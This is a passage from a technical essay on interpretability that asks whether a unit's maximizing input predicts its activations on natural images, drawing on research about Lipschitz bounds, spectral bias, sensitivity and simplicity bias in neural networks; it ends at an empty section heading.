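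This comparison uses the single steepest place, which the line from x* to a particular photograph may avoid. However, we can learn little about such lines from the published measurements. Khromov and Singh tested training images, averages of images, images with adversarial changes and, for small networks, inputs with added noise, and the lower bound stayed roughly the same. Gamba and colleagues found that the slope also stays bounded on random noise, far from any photograph. The networks don't seem to become extremely steep as soon as inputs leave the data, which is mildly encouraging for a user with an unnatural-looking x*, but none of the tested inputs came from activation maximization.

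The best evidence for a bias towards limited steepness comes from varying the size of the network. As a network gets wider, its error on new examples often falls, rises to a peak around the point where the network is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, and vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They used no explicit penalties such as weight decay. Like the error, steepness rose until the network was just wide enough to fit the training data, then fell for wider networks.

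Khromov and Singh independently found the same pattern. In one series of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, then fell to 106 at width 40. Gamba and colleagues measured a root mean square over the training data and Khromov and Singh took a maximum, so the pattern doesn't depend on that choice.

Gamba and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of weights θ¹. Its result can change in the same way whether the input changes or the weights do. To imitate a change δ in the input, it is enough to change the weights by at most ‖θ¹‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. A network whose output hardly reacts to small changes in its weights therefore can't react strongly to small changes in its input. In symbols,

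average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖θ¹‖²/m²) × average of ‖∇_θ f‖²,

where the averages are over the training data, θ stands for all the weights, and m is the magnitude of the smallest training input. They then connect sensitivity to the weights with how sharply the training loss curves around the solution, and they found that this curvature also peaks at the critical width and falls in wider networks. So there is a plausible route from the way large networks train to functions that are less steep.

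This implicit bias is real but relative. A large network is less steep than one that barely fits its data, but both are much steeper than before training. Steepness also depends on the data. As Khromov and Singh randomized more of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks became steeper for as long as they could still fit the labels. The sevenfold reduction between widths 10 and 40 is small compared with a shortfall of 200 or more.

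The layer-by-layer upper bound fails for transformers because standard attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant over unlimited inputs. Pixel values are limited, so a finite constant exists for images, but multiplying the layers' constants doesn't give it, and Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for their vision transformer. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes language models whose upper bound stays under a chosen value throughout training. With a bound below 10, a model with 145 million parameters predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text, while an ordinary model reached 39.4%. Matching the ordinary model required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

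10²⁶⁴ is an upper bound on the transformer's steepness, and the ResNet50 results show that such a bound can be far above the slopes that occur on real inputs. Still, its size shows that multiplying layer constants can't currently give a useful guarantee for a competitive language model.

### From the output to a hidden unit

All of these slopes are for the network's output, but feature visualization mostly studies units inside the network. Those units can be much steeper than the output if their rapid changes cancel in later layers. Suppose one hidden unit computes x + sin(1000x), another computes sin(1000x), and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The output is x, with a slope of 1, so measuring it would not reveal that the slopes of both hidden units reach about 1,000.

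Hidden units can also be steep simply because of how their weights are scaled. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network's outputs stay the same, but the neuron's Lipschitz constant becomes 1,000 times larger. A hidden unit's constant is therefore informative only after we divide it by the range of the unit's activation. This corrects for the rescaling, but not for the two units whose oscillations cancel.

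Even an output unit has some of this freedom. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the image to all 1,000 logits changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The "bell pepper" logit could therefore contain a steep component that it shares with every other logit, and the usual classification loss would not directly penalize it. The choice between logit and probability also affects the measurement. Khromov and Singh found that applying softmax to a network's outputs made the lower bound much smaller.

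How much trained networks use this freedom is an empirical question. Units that cancel each other take up weights without improving the output, so a penalty on large weights should discourage them. That is a reason to expect hidden units to be less steep than they could be, but we can't infer from it how steep they are.

The multiplication rule gives an upper bound for a hidden unit, using the layers below it and its own weights. For a linear unit in the first layer, the bound is exact and equals the length of the unit's weight vector. A few layers up, it becomes loose for the same reasons as before. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) uses a bound of this type for individual channels. An attacker plants a backdoor in a network so that a small trigger pattern in the image produces an answer the attacker chose. The method looks for the channels responsible by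 their large bounds. If it works as intended, steepness can differ a good deal between channels of one network, at least after an attack, and a user couldn't tell from a figure for the whole output whether a particular channel was one of the steep ones.

A single unit's slope is easy to measure directly, because one backward pass per image gives its gradient. The full Jacobian of an ImageNet classifier, by contrast, has 1,000 rows, so Khromov and Singh estimate that computing it once for every ImageNet image would take almost as much compute as training the network. For extrapolation, the useful quantity would be the unit's slope along the lines between x* and natural images, as a fraction of the unit's range.

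## Spectral bias: whether a slowly varying function has a broad peak

A Lipschitz bound allows a unit's activation to fall at the maximum rate as soon as the input leaves x*. A limit on how fast the unit can oscillate is stricter near the top, because a sum of low-frequency waves can't form a sharp point. The unit's highest peak must therefore be rounded and have some minimum width. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first and most easily, but it's less clear that this leaves trained units with broad peaks.

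### Function frequency and image frequency

"Frequency" can mean two things here. Function frequency is how rapidly a unit's activation oscillates as the input moves through input space. Image frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour changes across a single image.

If we brighten a plain black picture evenly until it is white, every picture along the way has an image frequency of zero. A unit whose activation rises and falls fifty times during the brightening still has a high function frequency. Conversely, if a linear unit's weights form a one-pixel checkerboard, its maximizing input at fixed magnitude is that checkerboard, which has the highest image frequency a pixel grid can hold. But the unit's activation changes linearly along any straight line through input space, without oscillating.

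Spectral bias concerns only the frequency of the function. So when an unconstrained search returns fine-grained noise, as it did for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, we can't infer from the noise how fast that unit oscillates.

### Why low frequencies come first

The usual explanation of spectral bias treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights. This approximation, known as the neural tangent kernel picture, is good for very wide networks because their weights move so little during training. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) uses it to calculate how long a two-layer network takes to learn a wave of a given frequency.

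Let r be the list of the network's current errors, one for each training input. All inputs share the same weights, so a gradient step that corrects the output at one input also moves the output at others. A table H records by how much: the entry H_ij is large if correcting the output at input j also moves the output at input i a lot. One step of size η then changes the errors to

r ← r − ηHr.

The eigenvectors of H are patterns of error that keep their shape under this step and only shrink. A pattern with eigenvalue λᵢ is multiplied by 1 − ηλᵢ at each step, so the fraction (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ of it remains after t steps. Any list of errors is a sum of these patterns, and each decays without affecting the others.

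For training inputs spaced evenly around a circle, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. The entries in H are largest for pairs of neighbouring inputs. Corrections at nearby inputs reinforce each other in a slow wave, where they have the same sign, but largely cancel in a fast wave, where they have opposite signs. The eigenvalues therefore fall as frequency rises. Basri and colleagues found that they fall roughly as 1/k² for a wave with k oscillations around the circle.

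Suppose the target is the sum of two equally large waves, a slow one with 4 oscillations and a fast one with 14. By the formula for the simplest network in the paper, the slow wave's eigenvalue is about 14.6 times the fast wave's. If each step removes 1.53% of the slow wave's error, it removes only 0.105% of the fast wave's. After 300 steps, 1% of the slow wave's error is left, along with 73% of the fast wave's. The fast wave's error takes about 4,400 steps to get down to 1%.

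Basri and colleagues also trained real networks on waves of many frequencies and recorded how long the networks took to reach an error of 5% on each wave. The time grew as about k^1.94 in a network with five hidden layers and k^2.11 in a residual network with ten, close to the calculated k². On a target that combined 4 and 14 oscillations, a network fitted the slow part after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and the whole function after about 22,000. That gap is far larger than a factor of 15, so the quadratic law is only a rough guide.

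In this picture, spectral bias is the tendency of a network to learn slow waves before fast ones. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) therefore distinguishes it from simplicity bias, a related effect. If the data contain the fast wave and training runs for long enough, the network learns the fast wave too. The order affects the finished function mainly where the data allow more than one fit, because once slow waves fit the training points, no error remains to make the network learn fast ones. Basri and colleagues illustrate this with a deep network trained on points with a gap in the middle. The network filled the gap with a slow wave, even though a more direct curve would also have joined the points.

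The strength of the bias depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall, which varies with the architecture. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) describes the quadratic decline for ordinary ReLU networks as rather slow, so they often fit unwanted medium and high frequencies. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) calculates that deep networks learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, while shallow ones don't. *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) gives an example in which the order reverses, with a k = 5 wave converging before a k = 1 wave because of that model's spectrum. *Neural Redshift* (2024) notes that replacing ReLUs with periodic functions, Gaussians or wavelets shifts the bias towards higher frequencies, which engineers do on purpose when a network has to store sharp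 image detail.

### Experiments with waves, noise and flowers

The experiments that gave spectral bias its name don't depend on the linear approximation. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network learned the low frequencies first. This happened even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, although fitting the larger wave first would have reduced the error faster.

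They then made small random changes to the weights of trained networks. The high frequencies in the output deteriorated much sooner than the low ones. They infer that the weight settings which produce high frequencies occupy a small volume, because many weights must be finely tuned to each other. This is a second reason to expect slowly varying functions, and it doesn't depend on when training stops.

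No one can compute the full set of frequencies directly for images, so Rahaman and colleagues used an indirect test. They took two classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and added the wave sin(k‖x‖) to the target, where ‖x‖ is the magnitude of the image. The network learned a slow wave along with the digits, which worsened its performance on clean validation data. It learned a fast wave later than the digits, so validation error dipped early in training and then rose again. The height of the fast wave hardly affected the best validation score.

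The last two experiments concern the data manifold. Rahaman and colleagues placed the training inputs on a closed curve in the plane, shaped like a flower with L petals. Position along the curve is given by z, which runs from 0 to 1, and the input at z lies at a distance of 1 + ½ sin(2πLz) from the centre. With L = 0 the curve is a circle. The targets were waves in z, with frequencies up to 200 in one experiment and up to 400 in the other. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the high frequencies.

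For example, a point's distance from the centre varies slowly over the plane, but it rises and falls 20 times along one circuit of a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. When data lie on a winding manifold like this one, a function that varies slowly over the input space can vary quickly along the data, so the network can produce the fast wave without using high frequencies in the plane.

This weakens the link between spectral bias and natural inputs. The images from a camera panning across a room also trace a curve through pixel space, presumably a very winding one. A unit could vary slowly over pixel space and still switch between high and low activations many times during the pan. A broad peak around x* would then cover a ball in pixel space that need not contain any connected or recognizable family of photographs.

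One of the illustrations is stronger evidence against the argument. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks, differing only in their random initial weights, to classify a wave of frequency 200 on the 20-petal flower. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the curve, but they differed significantly elsewhere in the plane. So spectral bias did not determine what the networks computed away from the data, even with only two input variables. If we searched the whole plane for each network's maximizing input, we might well find a different one for each, even though the networks agree on almost every natural input.

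### What a frequency limit would guarantee

Suppose for now that training imposed a strict limit on function frequency. Consider a unit f along a straight line through x*, with positions on the line written as single numbers. Assume that f is never greater than A in absolute value anywhere on the line, that it contains no frequency above B oscillations per unit of distance, and that it reaches A at x*. Then

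f(x) ≥ A cos(2πB|x − x*|) for |x − x*| ≤ 1/(2B).

The activation can't fall from its peak faster than a cosine wave of the highest permitted frequency. Tao (2026), in *Local Bernstein theory, and lower bounds for Lebesgue constants*, credits this inequality to Hörmander. M. Riesz proved a related result for sums of waves with whole-number frequencies, that the maximum of such a sum is at least a quarter of its shortest wavelength from any zero. Duffin and Schaeffer gave a unified treatment of this family of results.

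The proof that Tao gives is short. Under the same assumptions, the slope of f at any point satisfies

f′(x)² ≤ (2πB)²(A² − f(x)²).

When f is close to A, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the function must be nearly flat near its peak and can get steeper only as it descends. If we write f(x) = A cos(g(x)), with g(x*) = 0, the inequality implies that g changes by at most 2πB per unit of distance. At a distance s from the peak, |g| is therefore at most 2πBs, and the cosine bound follows.

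For a unit that ranges from 0 to 1, we can subtract ½ first, which adds no new frequencies. Then A = ½ and

f(x) ≥ ½ + ½ cos(2πB|x − x*|).

The activation stays above the midpoint up to a distance of 1/(4B), a quarter of the shortest wavelength, and can't reach its minimum before 1/(2B).

In the earlier one-variable example, the minimum at x = 0.2 and the maximum at x = 0.8 are 0.6 apart, so the frequency limit B must be at least 0.83. At that lower limit, the unit has to be a pure cosine, and the extremes determine it completely. If B = 1, the unit can't be steeper than π, or about 3.14, so we can compare the frequency limit with the Lipschitz constant it implies.

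| What the user knows | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | f(0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slope at most 3.14 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.37 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |
| frequency at most 1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.98 to 1 |

The frequency limit is the more useful of the two. It also gives the correct side of the midpoint for every input except those between 0.45 and 0.55.

For photographs, the bound has the same problem as the Lipschitz bound, because it also depends only on distance. For the bound to guarantee that the activation stays above the midpoint up to a distance of 137, which is typical between unrelated photographs, the unit's shortest wavelength would have to be at least 548.

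Trained units also break the assumptions. Rahaman and colleagues derived the frequency content of ReLU networks and found that it extends above every B. In most directions the content at frequency k declines as 1/k^(d+1), where d is the number of input variables, but in some directions it declines only as 1/k². These high-frequency tails come from the boundaries between the network's linear pieces. The earlier peak with a corner, 1 − 2|x − 0.8|, is 0.8 at x = 0.7, but the bound with B = 1 requires at least 0.90. For any B, the function falls below the bound close enough to the peak.

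A tail that is small everywhere reduces the guaranteed distance only slightly. If f differs from a strictly limited function by at most 1% of A, the same reasoning still guarantees about 87% of the original distance. A tail that is tiny on average but concentrated in one place is a more serious problem. For example, a unit might follow a slow wave between 0 and 0.8, except for one very narrow spike up to 1. Almost any average over the line would classify this unit as low-frequency. But activation maximization searches for the highest point, and if it finds the spike, the picture at x* carries no information about the broad hills that determine the unit's response to everything else. Evidence that a unit is mostly slow is therefore weaker at a maximizing input than at a randomly chosen one.

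It matters just as much that A is the maximum over the whole line. The function (cos t − 0.99)(cos t − 0.9), whose fastest component is cos 2t, has a local peak at t = 0. If that peak were global, the function would stay positive up to t = 0.79, but it reaches zero at t = 0.14. It can fall this soon because the peak is only 0.001 high and the function reaches 3.78 elsewhere. The bound therefore doesn't apply when a search stops at a local maximum, or at the edge of the permitted pixel range if the unit would keep rising beyond it. For many logits no finite A exists, since a ReLU network's output can grow linearly without limit as the input moves away.

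Weaker assumptions might be enough in principle. Tao proves local versions of the slope inequality, with error terms, for functions that are well behaved only near an interval, and says that a local version of the cosine bound could also be obtained. But being well behaved in this sense includes extending smoothly to complex-valued inputs, which a function with ReLU corners doesn't do. *Hörmander's Inequality and Point Evaluations in de Branges Space* (Bergman, 2024) extends the cosine bound to other classes of very smooth functions, but still requires the peak to be a maximum over the whole line in a suitable sense.

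### Frequencies on paths between photographs

Trained units have no strict frequency limit, so we need to measure how slowly they vary and where. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) develops two measurement methods for modern image classifiers.

The first extends the MNIST noise test to many classes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 training image a number S between 0 and 1, which oscillated with the magnitude of the image:

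S(x) = α(1 + sin(2πf(‖x‖ − average magnitude))).

Here f is the frequency of the noise, not a unit, and α sets the noise's strength. They then spread a fraction S of the correct label's probability evenly over all ten classes. With S = 0.5, a cat picture gets a target of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for each other class. They compared a network's validation loss on clean and noisy labels to tell when it began to learn the wave.

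They trained six convolutional networks in this way, with noise frequencies from 0 to 0.1. All six showed spectral bias, learning the slowest waves almost immediately and never learning the fastest within 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) delayed the learning of high frequencies. Greater width thus weakens spectral bias, although in earlier measurements wide networks were less steep than networks that could barely fit their data.

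In a variation, the noise oscillated along one chosen direction in pixel space instead of with overall magnitude. The directions were striped patterns, from coarse to fine, so this experiment varied image frequency while holding function frequency fixed. The networks learned the noise most readily along coarse patterns, which dominate natural images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not tell whether this happened because the training data covered those directions more densely, because fine patterns are weak in photographs, because the networks were convolutional, or through some combination of these.

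The second method needs no noise or retraining. It blends one validation image into another and records the network's class probabilities at evenly spaced steps. A discrete Fourier transform then splits these records into frequencies, and the score is the share of the frequency content above 0.05 oscillations per step. For CIFAR-10, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used 200 image pairs within each class and 200 for each combination of two different classes. When they tested the method on artificial functions of known frequency, the score rose with the frequency.

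During training, the networks became higher-frequency on paths between classes and lower-frequency on paths within a class. The gap between the two was larger in the more accurate of the six CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy ranged from 89.4% to 95.8%. More training data, better data augmentation and self-distillation (training a second copy of the network on the first one's outputs) also widened the gap. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, widened it when the blending was mild but had the opposite effect when the blending was strong.

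The results on ImageNet were less consistent. The gap in frequency between within-class and between-class paths widened during training in all ten models, and between-class frequencies rose. Within-class frequencies fell in some models, such as ResNets, and rose in others, such as CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. ResNet50 had higher frequencies within classes whose images vary more, but the CoAtNets did not clearly show this relationship.

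On CIFAR-10, a class output roughly forms a plateau. It is high and fairly even across images of its class, then changes quickly at the border. If x* lay on the same plateau as the photographs, the user could extrapolate from it and expect high activations on the whole class. But the user can't tell from the frequencies how far the plateau extends or whether x* is on it.

The threshold also counts fairly rapid variation as low-frequency. A CIFAR-10 step covers a distance of 1, and a path usually has 50 to 100 steps, so a wave just below the threshold can rise and fall 2.5 to 5 times between one photograph and the other. Even if a unit had no frequencies above the threshold, the cosine bound would guarantee only that it stays above its midpoint for 5 steps from the peak, or 5% to 10% of the path. "Low-frequency" in these experiments is a relative term for comparing networks or kinds of path,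 and doesn't mean that a single peak spans the distance between photographs.

Using class probabilities probably makes the plateaus look flatter than they are. With two classes, a class whose logit leads by 20 has a probability of almost exactly 1, and if the lead drops to 7, the probability is still above 0.999. A large change in the logit, which activation maximization usually tries to increase, would barely appear in the Fourier transform. More accurate networks may also be more confident within a class, in which case this flattening could explain part of their lower within-class frequency.

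For maximizing inputs, the choice of paths is the larger problem. Every path in the study runs between two natural images, and training pushes the outputs at such images towards the correct labels. Within a class, both ends have the same label, so some of the smoothness between them comes from the training data and not from a general preference for slow functions. Training doesn't constrain the output at x* in a comparable way. The within-class results do show slow variation at some off-manifold points, since a blend of two photographs isn't a natural image, as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge. But those points are averages of photographs, while an optimizer picks x* because the activation there is extreme. The scores also average over many paths and classes, so they would miss a narrow spike.

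### Low sensitivity in transformers

One word can't change gradually into another, so text has no small steps, and researchers who study transformers often measure sensitivity instead. For a function that takes a string of bits and outputs a single bit, the sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits whose flip would change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. With nine bits, the parity function, which reports whether the number of ones is odd, has a sensitivity of 9 at every string. The majority function averages about 2.5, because a flip changes its output only when the bits are split 5 to 4.

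Sensitivity is directly linked to frequency. Any function of bits, written as +1 and −1, is a sum of products of those bits, and the number of bits in a product corresponds to the frequency of a wave. Functions built from short products have low average sensitivity, while parity, the product of all the bits, has the highest possible frequency. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) treats a low-sensitivity bias as the counterpart of spectral bias for sequences. It proves that on long inputs a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at sharp minima of the loss, where small changes to the weights ruin the fit. Rahaman and colleagues saw a similar effect when they perturbed weights. Sensitivity also parallels frequency in the order of learning. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers and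 LSTMs, an older type of sequence model, both learn functions of increasing sensitivity as training proceeds, and that transformers end up with less sensitive functions than LSTMs do.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the measurement to images and ordinary text. They added random noise to one patch of an image, or to the numerical representation of one token, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Sensitivity is the fraction of trials in which the class changed. On CIFAR-10, the networks had similar training accuracy but very different sensitivities.

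| Network, trained on CIFAR-10 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 0.3673 |
| ConvMixer (convolutional, works on patches) | 0.0829 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 0.0827 |
| ViT-small (transformer) | 0.0050 |
| ViT-simple (transformer) | 0.0014 |

ConvMixer also divides the image into patches, so patches alone don't explain why the transformers are less sensitive. The difference was smaller among large pretrained ImageNet models, where a transformer had a sensitivity of 0.0191 and the convolutional ConvNext 0.0342. On a dataset of paraphrased sentences, an LSTM had a sensitivity of 0.15 and the transformer RoBERTa 0.002. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that the gap between architectures shrinks if the noise covers the whole input instead of one patch.

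Their theory supports a weaker claim than these numbers do. For transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention, they prove that the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel never increase as the products get longer, comparing even lengths with even and odd with odd. They call this a weak spectral bias because the eigenvalues may also stay the same. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the weights. It proves that on sufficiently long inputs, randomly initialized transformers have strings at which no single flip changes the output. A function that lacks such strings should then be practically unlearnable. FIRST, which returns the first bit, lacks them, yet transformers learned it without trouble at practical input lengths. The paper finds that the bias present at initialization persists after training,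 but training on a simple task can overcome it.

Some tasks also require the output to be sensitive to small changes in the input. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studies a path-finding problem in which one token names the destination, and changing that token changes the entire correct answer. The paper also cites evidence that small changes to a reasoning problem can strongly affect how well language models solve it.

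Low average sensitivity would not imply a broad peak even if it held for every unit. Vasudeva and colleagues add random noise to training inputs and record only the predicted class, whereas a maximizing input is a single, untypical point. For example, a unit could take 20 bits as input and output 1 only if all of them are 1. Flipping one bit can change the output for only 21 of the roughly one million possible strings, so the average sensitivity is about 0.00004, close to the lowest possible for a non-constant function of 20 bits. But at the maximizing input, the string of 20 ones, the sensitivity is 20, because changing any single bit takes the activation from its maximum to its minimum.

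## Simplicity bias: predicting from the form of the function instead of from nearness

A limit on steepness or on function frequency constrains the activation on a photograph based on its distance from the maximizing input x*, and photographs are too far from x* for that to help much. Simplicity might avoid this problem. If the user knows the general form of a unit's function and can fill in the missing details from x*, they can calculate the activation on any image, regardless of its distance from x*.

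### The maximizing input as a template

A linear unit, f(x) = w·x + b, is the clearest case. Among images of a fixed magnitude ρ, its maximizing input x* is the weight vector w rescaled to that magnitude. The unit's activation on any other image x follows from the product x*·x, which measures how well x matches x* pixel by pixel, so x* serves as a template. If we measure pixel values from mid-grey, −x* is the photographic negative of x* and 3x* is a high-contrast version. Both are at distance 2ρ from x*. If x* raises the activation by s above the constant b, the negative gives exactly b − s and the high-contrast version b + 3s. A Lipschitz bound depends only on distance, so it gives the same guarantee for both.

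Ranking images by their match to x* also works for some units that aren't linear. If f(x) = h(w·x) for some increasing function h, x* at fixed magnitude still points along w, so the user can rank all images correctly without knowing h. The ranking also works for a unit whose activation falls with distance from a stored picture, if the images have equal magnitude, because a closer image is then also a better match. However, tripling the contrast of x* raises the activation of the first kind of unit and can lower that of the second.

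All this assumes that the search limits the overall magnitude of the image. If it instead limits each pixel value to between 0 and 1, a linear unit is most active when every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every pixel with a negative weight is 0. The maximizing input then reveals only the signs of the weights. For example, the two units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. If only the first pixel is white, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1.

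By Theorem 6 of Geirhos and colleagues, the worst case for such units is as bad as with no assumptions at all. In their example, one unit responds to a bright first pixel and the other to a dark second pixel. A picture with a bright first pixel and a dark second one maximizes both, but when both pixels are bright, one unit is at its maximum and the other at its minimum. Theorem 7 extends this to the coarse prediction. (Their proof counts any two-pixel unit as recoverable if an all-black image minimizes it. The pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 seems to be a counterexample, so the problem is slightly wider than they state.)

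The typical case is better. If the weights follow a bell curve and pixel values vary independently, an input's match with a picture of the weights' signs correlates with the true activation at √(2/π), or about 0.80. But if 99% of the weights are tiny, the correlation drops to about 0.08, because the signs of those negligible weights add noise to most of the picture. Pixels in photographs aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

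Geirhos and colleagues note in their Remark 2 that regularization during the search could help. Suppose f is a linear unit with weights w, and we maximize f(x) − λ‖x − g‖², where g is a plain grey image. If λ is large enough to keep every pixel within its limits, the maximum is at x = g + w/(2λ), so the image shows the weights and not just their signs. An image prior weakens Premise 2, but for a linear unit it can make the result more informative.

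### Four meanings of "simple"

Deeper units aren't linear, so to justify the template reading we need a reason to think that training makes them similar enough to linear ones. Simplicity bias is the obvious candidate, but researchers use "simple" for at least four different properties.

"Simple" can mean that a function has a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so researchers estimate it, for example by compressing a table of the function's outputs. Other researchers count the function's linear pieces. f₁ and f₂, the two units with the same maximizing input but opposite activations at x = 0.5, have only three each. "Simple" can also mean that the network has small weights, or that it relies on a few features that are easy to extract, such as the water behind a water bird.

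Functions often have one of these properties without the others. The parity function, for example, has a short description but the highest possible function frequency. A bigger problem for the template reading is that a linear unit with 150,528 unrelated weights has a single linear piece but a very long description, because the program has to list every weight. So evidence that networks favour short descriptions isn't evidence that they favour linear units.

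*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) establishes a theoretical connection between small weights and short descriptions. It studies transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store their weights with a fixed precision. In such a network, every nonzero weight adds at least a fixed amount to the norm, the measure of the weights' overall size. A small norm therefore means few nonzero weights, and a short program can list them and simulate the network. Musat also showed how to turn any program into a network with a nearly minimal norm. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest possible norm, suitably scaled, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. But the theorem concerns only the network with the smallest norm for each function. Training with a penalty on large weights may not find that network, and the theorem doesn't cover how complicated its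 individual units are.

### How strongly networks favour short descriptions

Most of the evidence for simplicity bias concerns description length. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, started from the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and if we pick the weights at random, the probability of a function is the share of settings that give it.

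To estimate these probabilities they used a tiny network, with seven inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output that is also 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. All the frequent functions had output tables that compress well, in line with the bound

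P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on the probability by the same factor. A simple formula fitted the counts closely, and it puts the most probable function at about 1.1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory and is only an upper limit, so a particular simple function can still be rare. Larger networks have too many possible outputs to list, so Valle Pérez and colleagues looked at how a four-layer convolutional network with random weights labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Using a different measure of complexity, they again found that the more probable labellings were simpler.

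*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) works out how strong the bias has to be to offset the greater number of complex functions. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. So even an exponential preference for simple functions doesn't mean that nearly all random networks compute very simple ones, only that complex functions don't dominate because there are more of them.

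Changing the spread of the random weights changed the strength of the bias in networks with tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity. These networks had ten layers and the same seven binary inputs. With a small spread, the bias was about as strong as in ReLU networks, and the networks were almost equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. With a spread eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but the networks mostly computed complex functions.

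Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The weakly biased networks made many more errors when the target function was simple. The strongly biased networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones typically learned more complex functions. Both did badly on very complex targets.

These experiments used random weights or very small networks, so applying their results to ordinary training requires an assumption. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from all the weight settings that fit the training data. In that case, training rules out the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that the assumption is roughly true, and the results from their own trained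 networks were consistent with it.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found a larger discrepancy when data are scarce. It compared gradient descent with random sampling in networks whose weights take only two values. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical randomly sampled network that fit them all classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap narrowed over this range in all three architectures and on both datasets tested. Gradient descent therefore seems to add a bias of its own, which matters less with more data. However, these networks are very different from an ImageNet classifier, and accuracy on new digits is only indirect evidence about the form of the function.

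More data can also weaken the preference for simplicity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as a compressor that minimizes the bits needed to describe the function plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the training data. The description takes a fixed number of bits, while the corrections take more as examples are added. Suppose a network can classify digits by their shape or by a colour that correlates with the label. Using colour takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per example to correct, while using shape takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 bits per example. Colour then needs fewer bits in total below 4,500 examples, and shape needs fewer above that. Marty and colleagues tested the model on a set of coloured, watermarked digits they built, and report that networks switched between features in the predicted order.

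When a network has little training data, it may rely on one crude feature, which feature visualization could well expose with a maximizing input. A network trained on a million photographs benefits more from complicated combinations of features, and a single maximizing image may not show them all.

The bias also depends on the nonlinearity. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traced much of it to ReLUs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different nonlinearity would do better. They represented the nonlinearity as a curve with about 50 adjustable points and tuned it so that networks trained with it did well on held-out data. On four sets of small images, a curve that started as a ReLU ended up close to the GeLU, a widely used smoothed ReLU, and accuracy barely improved.

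But when the network had to output the class number as a quantity, more irregular curves worked better and the trained networks were more complex. Learned curves also helped on 16 tabular datasets, a type of data on which ReLU networks usually do worse than decision trees. The simplicity bias of ReLUs thus suits image classification, where feature visualization began, but we can't assume that it is as strong or useful elsewhere.

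### Simple units that x* doesn't explain

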